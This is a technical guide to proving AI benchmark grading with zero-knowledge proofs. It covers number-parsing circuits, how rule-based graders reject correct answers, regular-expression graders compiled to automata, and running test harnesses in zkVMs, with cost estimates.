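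Suppose the question is how many metres there are in a kilometre, the key is "1000.0" and the model answers "1,000". Finding the answer inside a longer reply is a separate computation. The circuit converts the answer to a fraction m/P, where m is the integer formed by all its digits and P is 10 raised to the number of decimal places. The auditor can convert the key the same way in advance and commit to the pair (10000, 10).

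The circuit starts with m = 0 and P = 1 and reads one byte at a time. For each byte, it looks up the current state and the byte in a public table. The state records, for example, how many digits have followed the last comma. The table returns the next state and four values: D is 1 if the byte is a digit, v is the value of the digit, E is 1 if the digit comes after the decimal point, and A is 1 if the text so far is a complete number. The circuit then updates m and P:

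- new m = m + D · (9m + v)
- new P = P + 9 · E · P

A digit therefore multiplies m by ten and adds v, and a comma leaves m unchanged. For "1,000", m takes the values 1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and P stays at 1. The circuit compares the two fractions by cross-multiplying. Here 1,000 × 10 equals 10,000 × 1, so d = 0 and e = 1. The mark is A · e, so text that is not a proper number scores 0.

| Step | Lookups | Multiplications |
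|---|---|---|
| Read the five bytes of "1,000" | 5 | 10 |
| Cross-multiply with the key | 0 | 2 |
| Test whether d is zero | 0 | 2 |
| Combine with A | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 15 |

This count leaves out multiplications by constants, which take almost no work to prove. A circuit for answers of up to 16 bytes always runs all 16 steps, for a total of 16 lookups and 37 multiplications. Thirteen states are enough for unsigned numbers with correctly placed commas, so the table has 13 × 256 = 3,328 rows. Proving the model takes far more work. For a sequence of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's proof uses more than 40 million lookups per token.

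The arithmetic must not wrap around. The prime in Solberg's system is 2,130,706,433. If the model answered 2130707433, which is 1,000 more than the prime, m would be 1,000 and the circuit would accept the answer. The prover can use a larger field, such as the 255-bit one in Liang and colleagues' system, or split the numbers into pieces. When the proof has to multiply two 30-bit numbers, Solberg splits them and handles ten bits at a time.

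When an answer only needs to be approximately right, a range check replaces the zero test. The auditor has to choose the tolerance for each question before seeing any outputs, because 3.14 may be an acceptable value of π in one question and too coarse in another.

### How often fixed rules reject correct answers

The table applies three rules to possible answers to the question of how many minutes are in a day and a half. The third rule is the number rule from the worked item.

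| Answer | Correct? | Exact text | Delete commas and spaces | Number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2160 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,160 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2160.0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2160 minutes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.16 × 10³ | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21,60 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A more permissive rule accepts more correct answers but can also accept wrong ones. If the correct answer is 2160, a rule that deletes commas will accept "21,60", which in many countries means 21.6. Checking for mathematical equivalence can also be too permissive. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a question that asks the model to simplify an expression, where an unsimplified answer is equivalent to the reference but should fail.

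Liu and colleagues collected 1,325,293 replies from more than 50 models on 15 datasets to build VerifierBench, a benchmark of answers that are hard to grade. Three small language models judged every reply. Math-Verify, a rule-based program that tests whether formulas are equivalent, also judged replies on the mathematics datasets. The researchers discarded replies on which these graders agreed. A larger model then judged the rest several times with different prompts, and people labelled most of the cases that remained in dispute. About 7% of the final test set consists of invalid items, such as incomplete replies, refusals and questions with a wrong answer key. The researchers used the annotators' explanations to identify more than 30 recurring error patterns in grading by language models.

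A grader's error rate on VerifierBench would overstate its error rate on an ordinary test, because VerifierBench excludes the easy cases. Two results from 2025 give rough estimates for ordinary tests. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose about 8 points, to 54%, when OpenAI stopped extracting answers with a regular expression. If the replacement made no mistakes, the regular expression had rejected at least 8 of every 54 correct answers, or about 15%. If the responses that Schnabl and colleagues could not parse on MMLU were right as often as the others, their program rejected about one correct answer in ten. Both tests are multiple-choice, so these errors come from failing to find the letter of the chosen answer in the response. When answers are numbers or formulas, a grader can also make mistakes in comparing them with the answer key.

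In the 500-item test, the model earned 148 marks on the short answers. If the rule had rejected one correct answer in ten, the true figure would be about 164, and the total score would be 68.2% instead of 65.0%. The error also differs between models. GPT-4.1's score, for example, hardly changed when OpenAI dropped the regular expression. A fixed rule can therefore favour the model whose style its author had in mind. Even converting a model to integers can alter its style. Solberg attributes most of the integer Qwen3-32B's loss on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, to a change in how it phrased its answers.

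Before committing to the grader, the auditor can measure how often the rule rejects correct answers by running it on several models' replies to spare items and reading every answer it rejects. Liu and colleagues instead trained a language model to compare answers with the key. Proving that kind of grading would require a second inference proof.

### Scoring without free text

A test can avoid these problems by not having the model write an answer. In one common form of multiple-choice scoring, the prompt ends where the answer letter should come, and the grader compares the model's logits for the tokens A, B, C and D. A logit is the score a language model computes for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, so the circuit can compare logits without computing probabilities. It needs three range checks to prove that no other option's logit exceeds the winner's,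 one equality test to compare the winner with the answer key, and a rule for ties. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token, which is enough if that token is one of the letters.

The grader can also compare the probabilities of the full text of each option. This takes one sequence per option, and the statement must specify whether to add or average the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, since adding favours short options. Solberg's logits are rounded to steps of 1/256, so two options closer together than that can tie. Song's system cannot support either method yet, because its first version does not cover token probabilities.

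Liang and colleagues run the model on a fixed sequence, without answer options, and prove the value of the loss −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ. Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position i, and mᵢ is 1 for the tokens that count and 0 for the others. To score a reference answer, the auditor sets m to 0 on the question and to 1 on the answer. A lower loss is better. The final step, from the model's last layer to the loss, accounts for at most 1.5% of the proving time.

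For sequences of 512 tokens, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements of each operation on synthetic data, not from a complete run on a real model. The protocol also treats the sequences as public, so a test with secret answers would need a version that commits to the sequences without revealing them.

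The loss can reveal fairly small changes in a model. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference much larger than the rounding error of their proof. But the auditor still has to find out what loss counts as good for each new task.

Recasting an open question in any of these ways changes what the test measures. With four options per question, random guessing gets an average of 50 out of 200 questions right, and a model can also find answers by elimination. Scoring the reference answer directly makes the result depend again on how the answer is written. Suppose a model assigns "2,160" a probability of 0.5 and "2160" a probability of 0.4. Its loss is 0.69 if the key contains the comma and 0.92 if it does not, although its ability to answer the question is the same in both cases.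 The loss may be much higher for a model that normally works through a problem before answering. If it would begin with "A day has 1,440 minutes", it assigns a low probability to starting with the number, even though its full reply would have been correct.

The loss also scores each token as if all the earlier ones had matched the reference, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it would when writing a long answer. The loss reflects performance even less well on coding tasks, because a working program can differ from the reference in almost every token.

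## Prove a regular-expression grader

The number rule applies once the grader has found the answer in the reply. Many graders find it with a regular expression. In the usual notation, ordinary characters stand for themselves, `[0-9]` stands for any digit, `+` means one or more of the item before it, `?` makes the item before it optional, and round brackets enclose the part to extract.

The worked solutions in GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, end with four hash signs, a space and the answer, and graders often expect the same from a model. Oumi, an open-source toolkit for training language models, looks for the answer with this pattern:

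`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The regular expression matches the marker "####", followed by an optional minus sign and then a run of digits, full stops and commas. Each backslash means that the next character is taken literally. The code collects every match, keeps the last one and deletes its commas, so "#### 2,160" becomes 2160.

XTuner, a similar toolkit, offers a strict rule that requires the marker and a flexible rule that takes the last number it finds. For the reply "2,160 minutes, or 36 hours", the strict rule finds nothing and the flexible rule returns 36. XTuner also searches only the last 300 characters of long replies. That is about 75 tokens, since an English token averages about four characters, although XTuner's developers call it a safe approximation for 300 tokens. A model can therefore fail just because it gives its answer and then explains it at length.

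Regular expressions often fail to extract the right answer. *xFinder* reports that they succeeded 74.38% of the time in the best evaluation framework it tested, compared with 93.42% for a 500-million-parameter language model trained for the task.

### From a pattern to a table of states

Software can convert a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time. A table gives the next state for each current state and character. The automaton for `# [0-9]+`, whose marker has only one hash sign to keep the table small, needs four states.

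| State | What the automaton has just read | Next state on # | On a space | On a digit | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A hash sign | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A hash sign and a space | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | The marker and at least one digit | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The automaton is in state 3, the accepting state, when the text read so far ends in a match. It is deterministic because each combination of state and character leads to exactly one next state.

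Suppose the question is how many hours are in a day and a half, and the key is 36. The model first gives the hours in one day, then corrects itself, so its reply is "# 24 # 36". The table can also extract the number by returning two more values, K and w. These update a running value m by the rule new m = K · m + w. The first digit of a marked number has K = 0, which erases the previous number. Later digits have K = 10. All other characters have K = 1 and w = 0, which leave m unchanged. m starts at −1, which no key equals.

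| Character | State | K | w | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | | −1 |
| # | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| space | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| space | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| # | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| space | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 36 |

### The circuit and its cost

For a reply with characters c₁ … cₙ, the prover supplies the states s₀ … sₙ and the values m₀ … mₙ. The circuit requires:

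- s₀ = 0 and m₀ = −1
- (sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, sᵢ, Kᵢ, wᵢ) is a row of the public table, for every i from 1 to n
- mᵢ = Kᵢ · mᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ, for every i from 1 to n

The last check depends on the grader. If a reply has to end with a marked number, the circuit checks that sₙ is 3. If a match anywhere is enough, the table maps every character read in state 3 to state 3, and the circuit still checks that sₙ is 3. If the grader takes the last marked number, the circuit ignores the final state and compares mₙ with the key. A reply without a marked number leaves m at −1 and scores 0.

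The padding after a short reply changes neither the state nor m. Extra states can count digits and reset m to −1 when a number is too long for the field.

A reply of n characters needs n lookups and n multiplications, however large the automaton is. The automaton determines the size of the table, which has one row for each combination of state and byte. The full GSM8K pattern needs eight states: the start, one for each hash sign, one for the space, one for the minus sign and one for the number. Its table has 8 × 256 = 2,048 rows. A 4,000-character reply takes 4,000 lookups, a tiny fraction of what the inference proof needs.

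Without lookups, the circuit has to test each character against the whole table. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the size of such a circuit is proportional to text length times number of states times alphabet size. For the same reply and pattern, that product is about 8.2 million.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta et al., 2026) measured the difference on 15 patterns and 64-byte texts. It implemented each pattern in Circom, where the circuit has to go through every transition for each byte, and in Noir, whose proof system has lookups. The Circom circuits grew 19-fold from the simplest pattern to the most complex, from 41,092 to 779,101 constraints. The largest Noir circuit was 1.34 times the size of the smallest.

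A deterministic automaton can be far larger than its pattern. If the pattern requires the tenth character from the end to be an "a", the automaton needs 1,024 states to record which of the last ten characters were "a". A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same character, needs only 11. It accepts a text if at least one path through its states ends in an accepting state.

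### Failing replies and the last match

Londhe and colleagues use nondeterministic automata. Their prover uses ordinary software to find a match, then gives the circuit the match's path through the automaton. The circuit checks that the path starts in a valid state, uses only transitions in the automaton's table, has no gaps and ends in an accepting state. These checks are enough for their intended use, which is proving that a signed email contains a certain sender's address.

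These checks alone would leave a grader's circuit underconstrained, because they prove only that a match exists. In the reply "# 24 # 36", the pattern `# [0-9]+` has valid paths for 24, 36, 2 and 3, since one digit is enough, so the prover could choose any of the four as the answer.

Showing the verifier one failing path does not prove that a reply has no match, because another path might succeed. There are three ways to prove that every path fails.

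The first is the deterministic automaton above. It has only one possible run on a given text, so if that run never reaches an accepting state, the text contains no match.

*Privacy-Preserving Regular Expression Matching using Nondeterministic Finite Automata* (Luo, Weng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the smaller nondeterministic automaton but follows all its paths at once. The circuit stores one bit per state, which is 1 if some path could have reached that state. After each character it updates all the bits, including those for states that the automaton can enter without reading anything. Luo and colleagues prove that two passes over the states in a fixed order always find these states, so the circuit avoids the usual search, whose steps would depend on the secret text. If the accepting state's bit is 0 at the end, no path matches.

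Reef, a system by Angel and colleagues, uses an automaton with two kinds of state. An ordinary state needs only one successful continuation, while at a "for all" state several branches read the same text independently and all must succeed. Reef can prove that a text matches a pattern or that it doesn't.

The rule "take the last match" combines both problems, since the prover has to show that a match exists and that no other follows it. The prover can prove the match at a stated position and then prove that the rest of the reply contains no other. A circuit that keeps the running value m handles both problems in one pass, because it reads the reply to the end and overwrites m with each new marked number.

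In some graders, the last match can differ from the rightmost string that fits the pattern. The usual search function goes through the text from left to right and resumes where the previous match ended. With the pattern `[0-9][0-9]` and the text "123", it finds 12, resumes at the 3 and finds no other match, so its last match is 12, even though the rightmost two digits are 23. The circuit has to follow the original software's search order.

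XTuner's 300-character window would let a circuit read a fixed number of characters, however long the reply was. Because Python measures the window in characters, which can take up to four bytes each, the window can cover 300 to 1,200 bytes. The circuit reads bytes, so it has to find the start of the window by counting only the bytes that begin a character.

### Greedy matching, lookarounds and backreferences

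A `+` is normally greedy: it takes as many characters as it can while still allowing a match. Adding a question mark, as in `+?`, makes it lazy, so it takes as few as possible. Suppose the reply is "answer: 3.5." and the pattern is `answer: (.+)\.`, where the unescaped dot matches any character except a line break. The greedy version extracts 3.5 and the lazy version extracts 3. Both versions match the same replies, so a proof that a match exists is the same for either.

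Londhe and colleagues say that their system preserves the difference between greedy and lazy matching, but only the software that finds the match does so. None of the circuit's four checks tests which of several valid paths the prover supplies, so a dishonest prover could run different software and submit the greedy path for a lazy pattern. A grader's circuit would also have to prove that a greedy match is the longest possible and a lazy match the shortest.

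It is often easier to rewrite the pattern so that only one ending is possible. ZK Email's *Regex* documentation page recommends the form `[^x]+x`, which matches everything up to the first x because `[^x]` means "any character except x". This changes the grader, so the auditor has to rewrite the pattern before committing to the grader.

A lookaround tests the text before or after a position without including it in the match. For example, `[A-D](?!.*[A-D])` matches an option letter that no other option letter follows. The dot doesn't match a line break by default, so this pattern checks only the rest of the line. A finite automaton can still recognise a pattern after lookarounds are added, but it may need exponentially more states. Reef, the system by Angel and colleagues, avoids this increase with "for all" states. In their example, which matches texts of two to six characters that contain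 both an "a" and a "b", an ordinary nondeterministic automaton needs 17 states and Reef's needs six.

A backreference matches only a repeat of the text that an earlier part of the pattern matched. The pattern `(.+) = \1` matches "7 = 7" but not "7 = 8". A finite automaton can't do this when the repeated text can be arbitrarily long, because it would have to store all of that text. None of the systems discussed here supports backreferences.

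Nested brackets cause a similar problem. Many mathematics graders look for the answer inside `\boxed{ }`, but the answer may itself contain braces, as in `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. An automaton can find the matching brace only up to a fixed depth, and it needs a separate set of states for each level. The auditor can set a limit of, say, five levels and specify what mark more deeply nested answers get. If a grader doesn't fit these limits, the prover can run the ordinary regular-expression library inside a zkVM.

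### Four systems compared

Reef is the most general of the four systems. Where a pattern allows any characters, as `.*` does, the prover can skip ahead without processing the characters in between. This let Reef prove facts about a DNA sequence of 32.3 million letters in under half a minute, using eight proof steps for a match and one for a non-match. For a 415-character email, Reef took 3.5 seconds, while a circuit that ran a deterministic automaton without lookup tables took more than two hours.

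Graders of model replies benefit less from skipping, because the circuit must read everything after a match to show that it is the last one. Reef also needs a commitment that lets the prover open single characters. Londhe and colleagues point out that an ordinary hash doesn't allow this, so the prover would also have to prove that the hash and Reef's commitment are to the same text. This applies to C_Y, the hash that links the grader to the inference proof.

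The zk-regex compiler, which ZK Email developed for proofs about emails, turns a pattern into a Circom circuit for a deterministic automaton. According to ZK Email's documentation, the compiler does not support lookarounds, repetition counts such as `{2,4}`, patterns with more than one accepting state, or patterns for which greedy and lazy matching give different results. The last restriction rules out the GSM8K pattern, because a lazy version would stop after one digit. The compiler also uses the first match in a text, whereas the GSM8K graders use the last.

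zkSecurity (2024), a firm that audits cryptographic software, had three people examine the compiler and the related email circuits for two weeks. They found that patterns of the `[^x]` kind could make proofs unsound and that the symbols for the start and end of a line didn't work. The circuit could also reveal private text when there was no match, and patterns containing the "or" sign crashed the compiler. ZK Email's developers fixed all the concrete problems of high and medium severity, but zkSecurity still recommended substantial changes and another audit.

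The circuit that zkSecurity describes has another weakness that would matter for grading. It starts a new match only after the current attempt fails, and by then it may have passed the beginning of the real one. If the marker is "#### " and a reply has five hash signs before the space, the circuit would fail at the fifth hash, treat it as the first hash of a new marker, and fail again at the space. An ordinary search would skip the extra hash and find the answer. A circuit of this design can therefore "prove" that a reply contains no answer when it does.

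Londhe and colleagues redesigned zk-regex. Their version accepts lazy patterns, repetition counts and the "or" sign, but not lookarounds, and it can prove that a text matches a pattern but not that it doesn't. Their Noir circuit encodes a move from state s to state s′ on byte b as the number s + 257b + 257²s′. These numbers are unique only if s is below 257. State 257 reading byte 0 would have the same number as state 0 reading byte 1 if both moved to the same state, so a larger automaton needs a different formula.

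Luo and colleagues' circuit can prove both matches and non-matches. It computes every reachable state, so an output of 0 establishes that there is no match, although Angel and colleagues list non-matches among the things it can't do. The circuit's algorithm, as printed, has a misplaced bracket. As a result, a wildcard, which should match any single character, switches on its state even when no path has reached the state before it. The pattern for "a, any character, b" would then accept "cb".

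The table gives the results from the three research papers. The hardware differed, and Reef's times include finding the match.

| System and task | Length of text | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reef, password, no match | 9 characters | 3.1 s | 32 KB |
| Reef, redacted email | 1,000 characters | 6.7 s | 33 KB |
| Reef, DNA, match | 32.3 million characters | 26.4 s | 34 KB |
| Reef, DNA, no match | 32.3 million characters | 14.2 s | 34 KB |
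| Luo and colleagues, 97-byte pattern | 128 bytes | 0.57 s | 379 KB |
| Older zk-regex design, 14 patterns | 64 bytes | 0.9–2.6 s | 128 bytes |
| Londhe and colleagues, Circom, 15 patterns | 64 bytes | 1.4–8.5 s | 128 bytes |
| Londhe and colleagues, Noir, 15 patterns | 64 bytes | 0.28–0.59 s | 14 KB |

The commitment to the DNA sequence adds another 131 KB. Reef's verifier needed less than a second in every test.

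Model replies are longer than most of these texts. For a text of m bytes and a pattern of length n, Luo and colleagues' circuit has 16mn + 6(m + 1)(n + 1) gates. A 4,000-byte reply and a 50-byte pattern need 4.4 million gates, 16 times as many as for the 97-byte pattern in the table. If time and size grow in proportion to the number of gates, each reply would take about 9 seconds and 6 MB, and the 200 short answers in the example test would take half an hour.

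Luo and colleagues also built two-party protocols in which one party holds the text, the other holds the pattern, and neither sees the other's data. An auditor could use one to hide the pattern from the developer. Matching a 63-byte pattern against a 512-byte text took 4 seconds on a local network. But these protocols are secure only if both parties follow them, and they leave no proof for anyone else to check, so they don't suit a test in which the developer might cheat.

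For a public pattern and replies of a few thousand characters, the deterministic automaton with a lookup table is probably the best choice. It reads the whole reply and has only one possible run, so the same circuit proves matches, non-matches and the last match. If the automaton gets too large, the alternative is to follow all paths at once.

### Test the compiled grader against the original

The auditor should test the compiled grader before committing to it. For the GSM8K pattern, the test set should include replies like these.

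| End of the reply | What Oumi's rule extracts |
|---|---|
| `#### 2,160` | 2160 |
| `#### 2,160.` | 2160. (with the full stop) |
| `##### 2160` | 2160 |
| `####2160` | Nothing |
| `#### $2,160` | Nothing |
| `#### 2 160` | 2 |
| `#### 1,440, no, #### 2,160` | 2160 |
| `#### 2,160, no, #### unknown` | 2160 |

The compiled grader has to reproduce all of these results, including the ones that look wrong. If the auditor wants to accept the second reply, for example, both versions of the grader need the same change.

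- Run both graders on several thousand real replies from different models, and compare the extracted text as well as the marks. If they agree on 3,000 randomly chosen replies, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.1%.
- Include replies in unexpected formats. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a model answering multiple-choice questions with "Correct Answer: (D) I, II, and III", with a boxed letter B, and with the name "Merton" followed by a remark that it wasn't sure. On a test with options A to J, a rule that takes the last single capital letter would read the Roman numeral I in the first reply as the answer.
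- Add empty replies, replies that stop in the middle of a number, very long numbers, full-width digits and line breaks in different places.
- Try every short string. With five symbols (a hash, a space, a digit, a comma and a letter) there are 488,281 strings of up to eight characters, and they include the case of five hash signs.
- Check that both versions give the notation the same meaning. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break. In the Rust library that Londhe and colleagues use, it normally matches only at the very end.
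- Test lazy patterns separately. Londhe and colleagues warn that conversion to a deterministic automaton may silently turn lazy matching into greedy matching.
- Try to prove false results. Change a state, the extracted number or the position of the match in the witness, and confirm that the verifier rejects the proof. Comparing correct runs can't reveal a circuit that also accepts incorrect ones.
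- Publish the pattern, the compiler version and the hash of the resulting table, so that verifiers can rebuild the table themselves.

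## Run unit tests or a proof checker in a zero-knowledge virtual machine

The 200 coding tasks in the example test need a grader that runs the model's code. A regular-expression circuit follows a table that the auditor fixed in advance, but generated code can loop, call itself and use memory in ways nobody foresaw. A zkVM can handle such code because its circuit describes a processor. The test runner is a program for that processor. It takes the model's code as part of its input, calls it, and compares the results with the expected ones.

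### From the test runner to a proof

In one of the tasks, the model has to write a Python function that converts days and hours into minutes. A hidden test calls the function with 1 day and 12 hours and expects 2160. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes the usual zkVM workflow, which has five steps for this task:

1. The auditor writes the test runner, usually in Rust, and an ordinary compiler translates it into RISC-V, an open instruction set that many zkVMs use. The result is the guest program.
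2. A second program, the host, runs on the developer's ordinary computer and passes the model's reply and the hidden tests to the guest.
3. The zkVM executes the guest and records a trace of every instruction and every memory access.
4. The prover turns the trace into a proof. The guest's code determines which values become public.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the public values and an identifier of the guest program, without running the program.

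If the model's function were compiled directly to RISC-V, running the hidden test would produce a trace roughly like the one below. The program counter is the address of the current instruction, and r1 to r3 are registers, the processor's small, fast storage slots.

| Program counter | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | r1 = 1 × 1,440 | 1,440 |
| 104 | r2 = 12 × 60 | 720 |
| 108 | r1 = r1 + r2 | 2,160 |
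| 112 | If r1 differs from 2,160, jump to 200 | No jump |
| 116 | r3 = 1 | The test passes |

The circuit compares each row with the next. CertiK's *Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines (ZKVMs) in Practice* explains that, for an addition, the circuit checks that the result equals the sum and that the program counter advances by four bytes. If the function had returned 2,100, the equation for the row at 112 would force a jump to 200, so the prover could not continue to the row that records a pass.

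Memory needs a separate check, because a program may read a value millions of steps after storing it. In the method CertiK describes, each access adds the address's previous record to a collection R and its new record to a collection S. Each record has the form (time, address, value). Suppose address 50 holds 0 at the start, and the program writes 2,160 there at step 3 and reads it at step 7.

| Access | Added to R | Added to S |
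|---|---|---|
| Write at step 3 | (0, 50, 0) | (3, 50, 2160) |
| Read at step 7 | (3, 50, 2160) | (7, 50, 2160) |

The initial memory together with S must equal the final memory together with R. In this example, both sides contain the same three records. If the prover claimed that the read had returned 1,440, the record (3, 50, 2160) would appear on only one side. The circuit also requires each previous record to have an earlier time than the new one.

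A long trace doesn't fit into one circuit, so the zkVM cuts it into pieces and proves each separately. Each piece must start with the program counter and memory contents that the previous piece ended with. The zkVM then combines the proofs in groups, producing for each group one new proof that the group's proofs are valid, and repeats this until a single proof remains.

The program identifier tells the verifier which guest ran. In RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM, it is a hash of the guest's code and initial data, according to Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*. SP1, another widely used zkVM, derives a verification key from the compiled program. Baird, in *SP1 and zkVMs*, advises security auditors to regenerate this key themselves. For the coding tasks, the identifier can serve as the grader commitment C_G. The auditor should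 publish the test runner's source code and the exact compiler version with it, so that any verifier can rebuild the guest and compare. (A compiler bug can still make the guest behave differently from its source code.)

The identifier doesn't cover the input, and the developer controls the host. Baird therefore treats everything the host supplies as untrusted. For the coding tasks, that includes the reply and the tests, so the guest should do the following:

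1. Hash the reply's tokens and the tests, and stop if the hashes don't match the published commitments C_Y and C_K.
2. Convert the tokens to text and extract the code by a fixed rule.
3. Run the code against every test, within fixed limits on steps and memory.
4. Output the item number, the commitments and the mark.

If every item's mark is public, readers can see which tasks the model failed. The 500 marks in the example are private, so the guest should output a commitment to each mark rather than the mark itself. A final proof opens all 500 commitments and adds up the marks.

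The auditor also has to check that the proofs hide their inputs. Ron and Monperrus point out that zero knowledge is optional in zkVMs, and many users want only a short proof they can check quickly. A proof made without zero knowledge might leak parts of the hidden tests.

### Run generated Python in an interpreter

Python programs normally run in an interpreter, which reads the code and carries out its operations one by one. To grade Python in a zkVM, the auditor compiles the interpreter and the test runner into the guest. The guest then takes the model's code as input data, so the program identifier is the same for all 200 tasks.

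EQTY Lab's *PyZero*, a 2024 prototype, works this way. It compiles a modified version of RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, to RISC-V and runs it in RISC Zero. The user supplies a script, can hide chosen lines or arguments, and receives a proof of the script's execution. A grader would also need the commitment checks above, because a proof about hidden lines doesn't show that the model wrote them. PyZero has no published releases, and its instructions require a pre-release toolchain from February 2024.

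There doesn't seem to be a maintained Python grader for zkVMs yet. One could become easier to build because CPython, the standard Python interpreter, gained official support for RISC-V in August 2026 (Ulbrych, 2026, *RISC-V is now officially supported by CPython!*). That support is for RISC-V computers with an operating system. A zkVM doesn't have one, so someone would still have to replace the interpreter's calls to the operating system.

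The other route goes through WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that CPython already compiles to. eth-act's *WASRISC* translates WebAssembly programs into C and then into RISC-V code for zkVMs. In eth-act's measurements on an ordinary emulator, an Ethereum program written in Rust executed 3.7 times as many instructions this way as when compiled directly, and one written in Go executed 8.9 times as many. eth-act gives no figures for Python.

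A replacement interpreter may differ from CPython in small ways, and RustPython cannot load most libraries written in C. As with a compiled regular expression, the auditor should test the replacement against CPython before committing to the guest.

If the reply is in a compiled language such as C and the developer compiles each function together with the test runner, every reply has its own program identifier, and the verifier cannot tell what the program contains. The developer would also have to prove the compilation, which Ron and Monperrus show how to do. They ran a small C compiler of about 10,000 lines inside RISC Zero and proved the compilation of 252 source files, 52 of them from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. Each proof shows that the compiler produced a given output from given source code. Their compiler produces code for x86 processors, so a grader would need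 a version that produces RISC-V. Interpreting the C code inside a fixed guest would avoid the extra proof but take more cycles.

### Replace whatever depends on the machine

A guest has no operating system, so it cannot open files or connect to the internet. It also has to produce the same result whenever it is given the same input. The auditor therefore has to replace several things that tests normally rely on.

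| What the tests normally use | Substitute in the guest |
|---|---|
| Time limit in seconds | Limit on the number of steps |
| Clock | Fixed date, or a count of steps |
| Random numbers | Generator with a seed derived from the commitments |
| Files | Contents supplied as input and checked against a committed hash |
| Network | Recorded responses that the auditor has committed to |
| Threads | The same work in a fixed order on one thread |
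| Floating-point instructions | Software that does the same arithmetic with whole numbers |
| Native libraries, such as NumPy | A version compiled for RISC-V, or one written in Python |

Python randomises string hashes each time it starts, which can change the order in which a program iterates over a set. The auditor also has to fix the seed for these hashes, which is easy to overlook.

Floating-point arithmetic needs care because some tests compare results exactly. Correct software emulation gives the same answers as hardware for addition and multiplication, but functions such as sine can differ in the last digit between libraries. Proving the emulation also takes an extremely large amount of computation, according to *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025).

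A step limit is not quite equivalent to a time limit, because some instructions take far longer than others on ordinary processors, while most require about the same work in RISC Zero and SP1. Gassmann and colleagues report that replacing a division with several simpler instructions made code 3.5 times as fast on an x86 processor, but proving it in RISC Zero took 40% longer. A solution that just meets a time limit on a normal computer may therefore exceed a step limit, or the reverse. To set the step limit, the auditor can run a reference solution in the guest and allow, say, ten times as many steps as it uses.

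Some tasks can't be graded meaningfully after these changes. For example, a test for errors that occur only when two threads run at once can't detect them on a single thread, so the auditor should exclude such tasks before finalizing the item list.

### Make crashes and endless loops count as failures

Model-written code that crashes or never finishes should score 0, and the developer has to be able to prove that score. The guest must be designed for this, because it may yield no proof at all if it panics (stops abruptly on an error). Baird recommends panicking on invalid input so that nobody can prove a result from it. In Zesu, a program by the software company Consensys that checks Ethereum blocks inside zkVMs, a panic triggers an illegal instruction and no exit status reaches the surrounding code, according to the company's *zkVM symbol reference*.

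The test runner therefore has to treat a failing reply as an ordinary result. If the model's code raises an error, the interpreter catches it, and the guest sets the mark to 0 and finishes normally. Zesu reports failures in a similar way. Consensys reserves one byte of Zesu's 43-byte public output for the result of the check, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The proof verifies in both cases, and the verifier then reads the byte.

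To stop endless loops, the interpreter counts the Python operations it carries out and halts at the limit. But a single operation can involve an enormous amount of work, such as `10**10**10`, which produces a number with ten billion digits. The interpreter therefore also needs limits on the size of numbers, total memory and the depth of nested function calls, and it has to check them before it starts an operation.

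The zkVM's own exit codes are a less reliable way to record a failure. In RISC Zero, a guest that halts can return 0 for success or 1 for an error, according to the *risc0-binfmt 3.0.4* documentation. A code of 1 could mean that the model's code failed or that the host supplied bad input. RISC Zero's *Enum risc0_zkvm::ExitCode* also lists a session limit as an exit condition, but the host sets that limit. The limit that determines the mark must therefore be inside the guest, where the program identifier covers it.

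The interpreter may still have a bug that lets some reply crash the whole guest. A bug in the zkVM can also make a correct run impossible to prove, and zkSecurity reports finding such bugs while testing SP1, Pico and OpenVM. A missing proof must not count as a 0, so the statement should specify a fallback in advance, such as having the auditor run that item privately. The published result should include the number of items that needed the fallback.

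### Estimate the proving time and the price

zkVM developers measure work in cycles. A cycle is one step of the virtual processor and usually corresponds to one instruction. The proving time is approximately:

proving time = number of cycles ÷ proving rate + fixed overhead

Developers give the proving rate in megahertz (MHz), or millions of cycles per second. The companies that build the systems reported the following rates.

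| System | Hardware | Program | Proving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVM 2.0, January 2026 | 16 RTX 5090 GPUs | CoreMark | 139 MHz |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | 1 RTX 5090 GPU | CoreMark | 19.4 MHz |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, April 2026 | 64 RTX 5090 GPUs | CoreMark | 964 MHz |
| Airbender, 2025 | 1 H100 GPU | Fibonacci numbers | 21.8 MHz |
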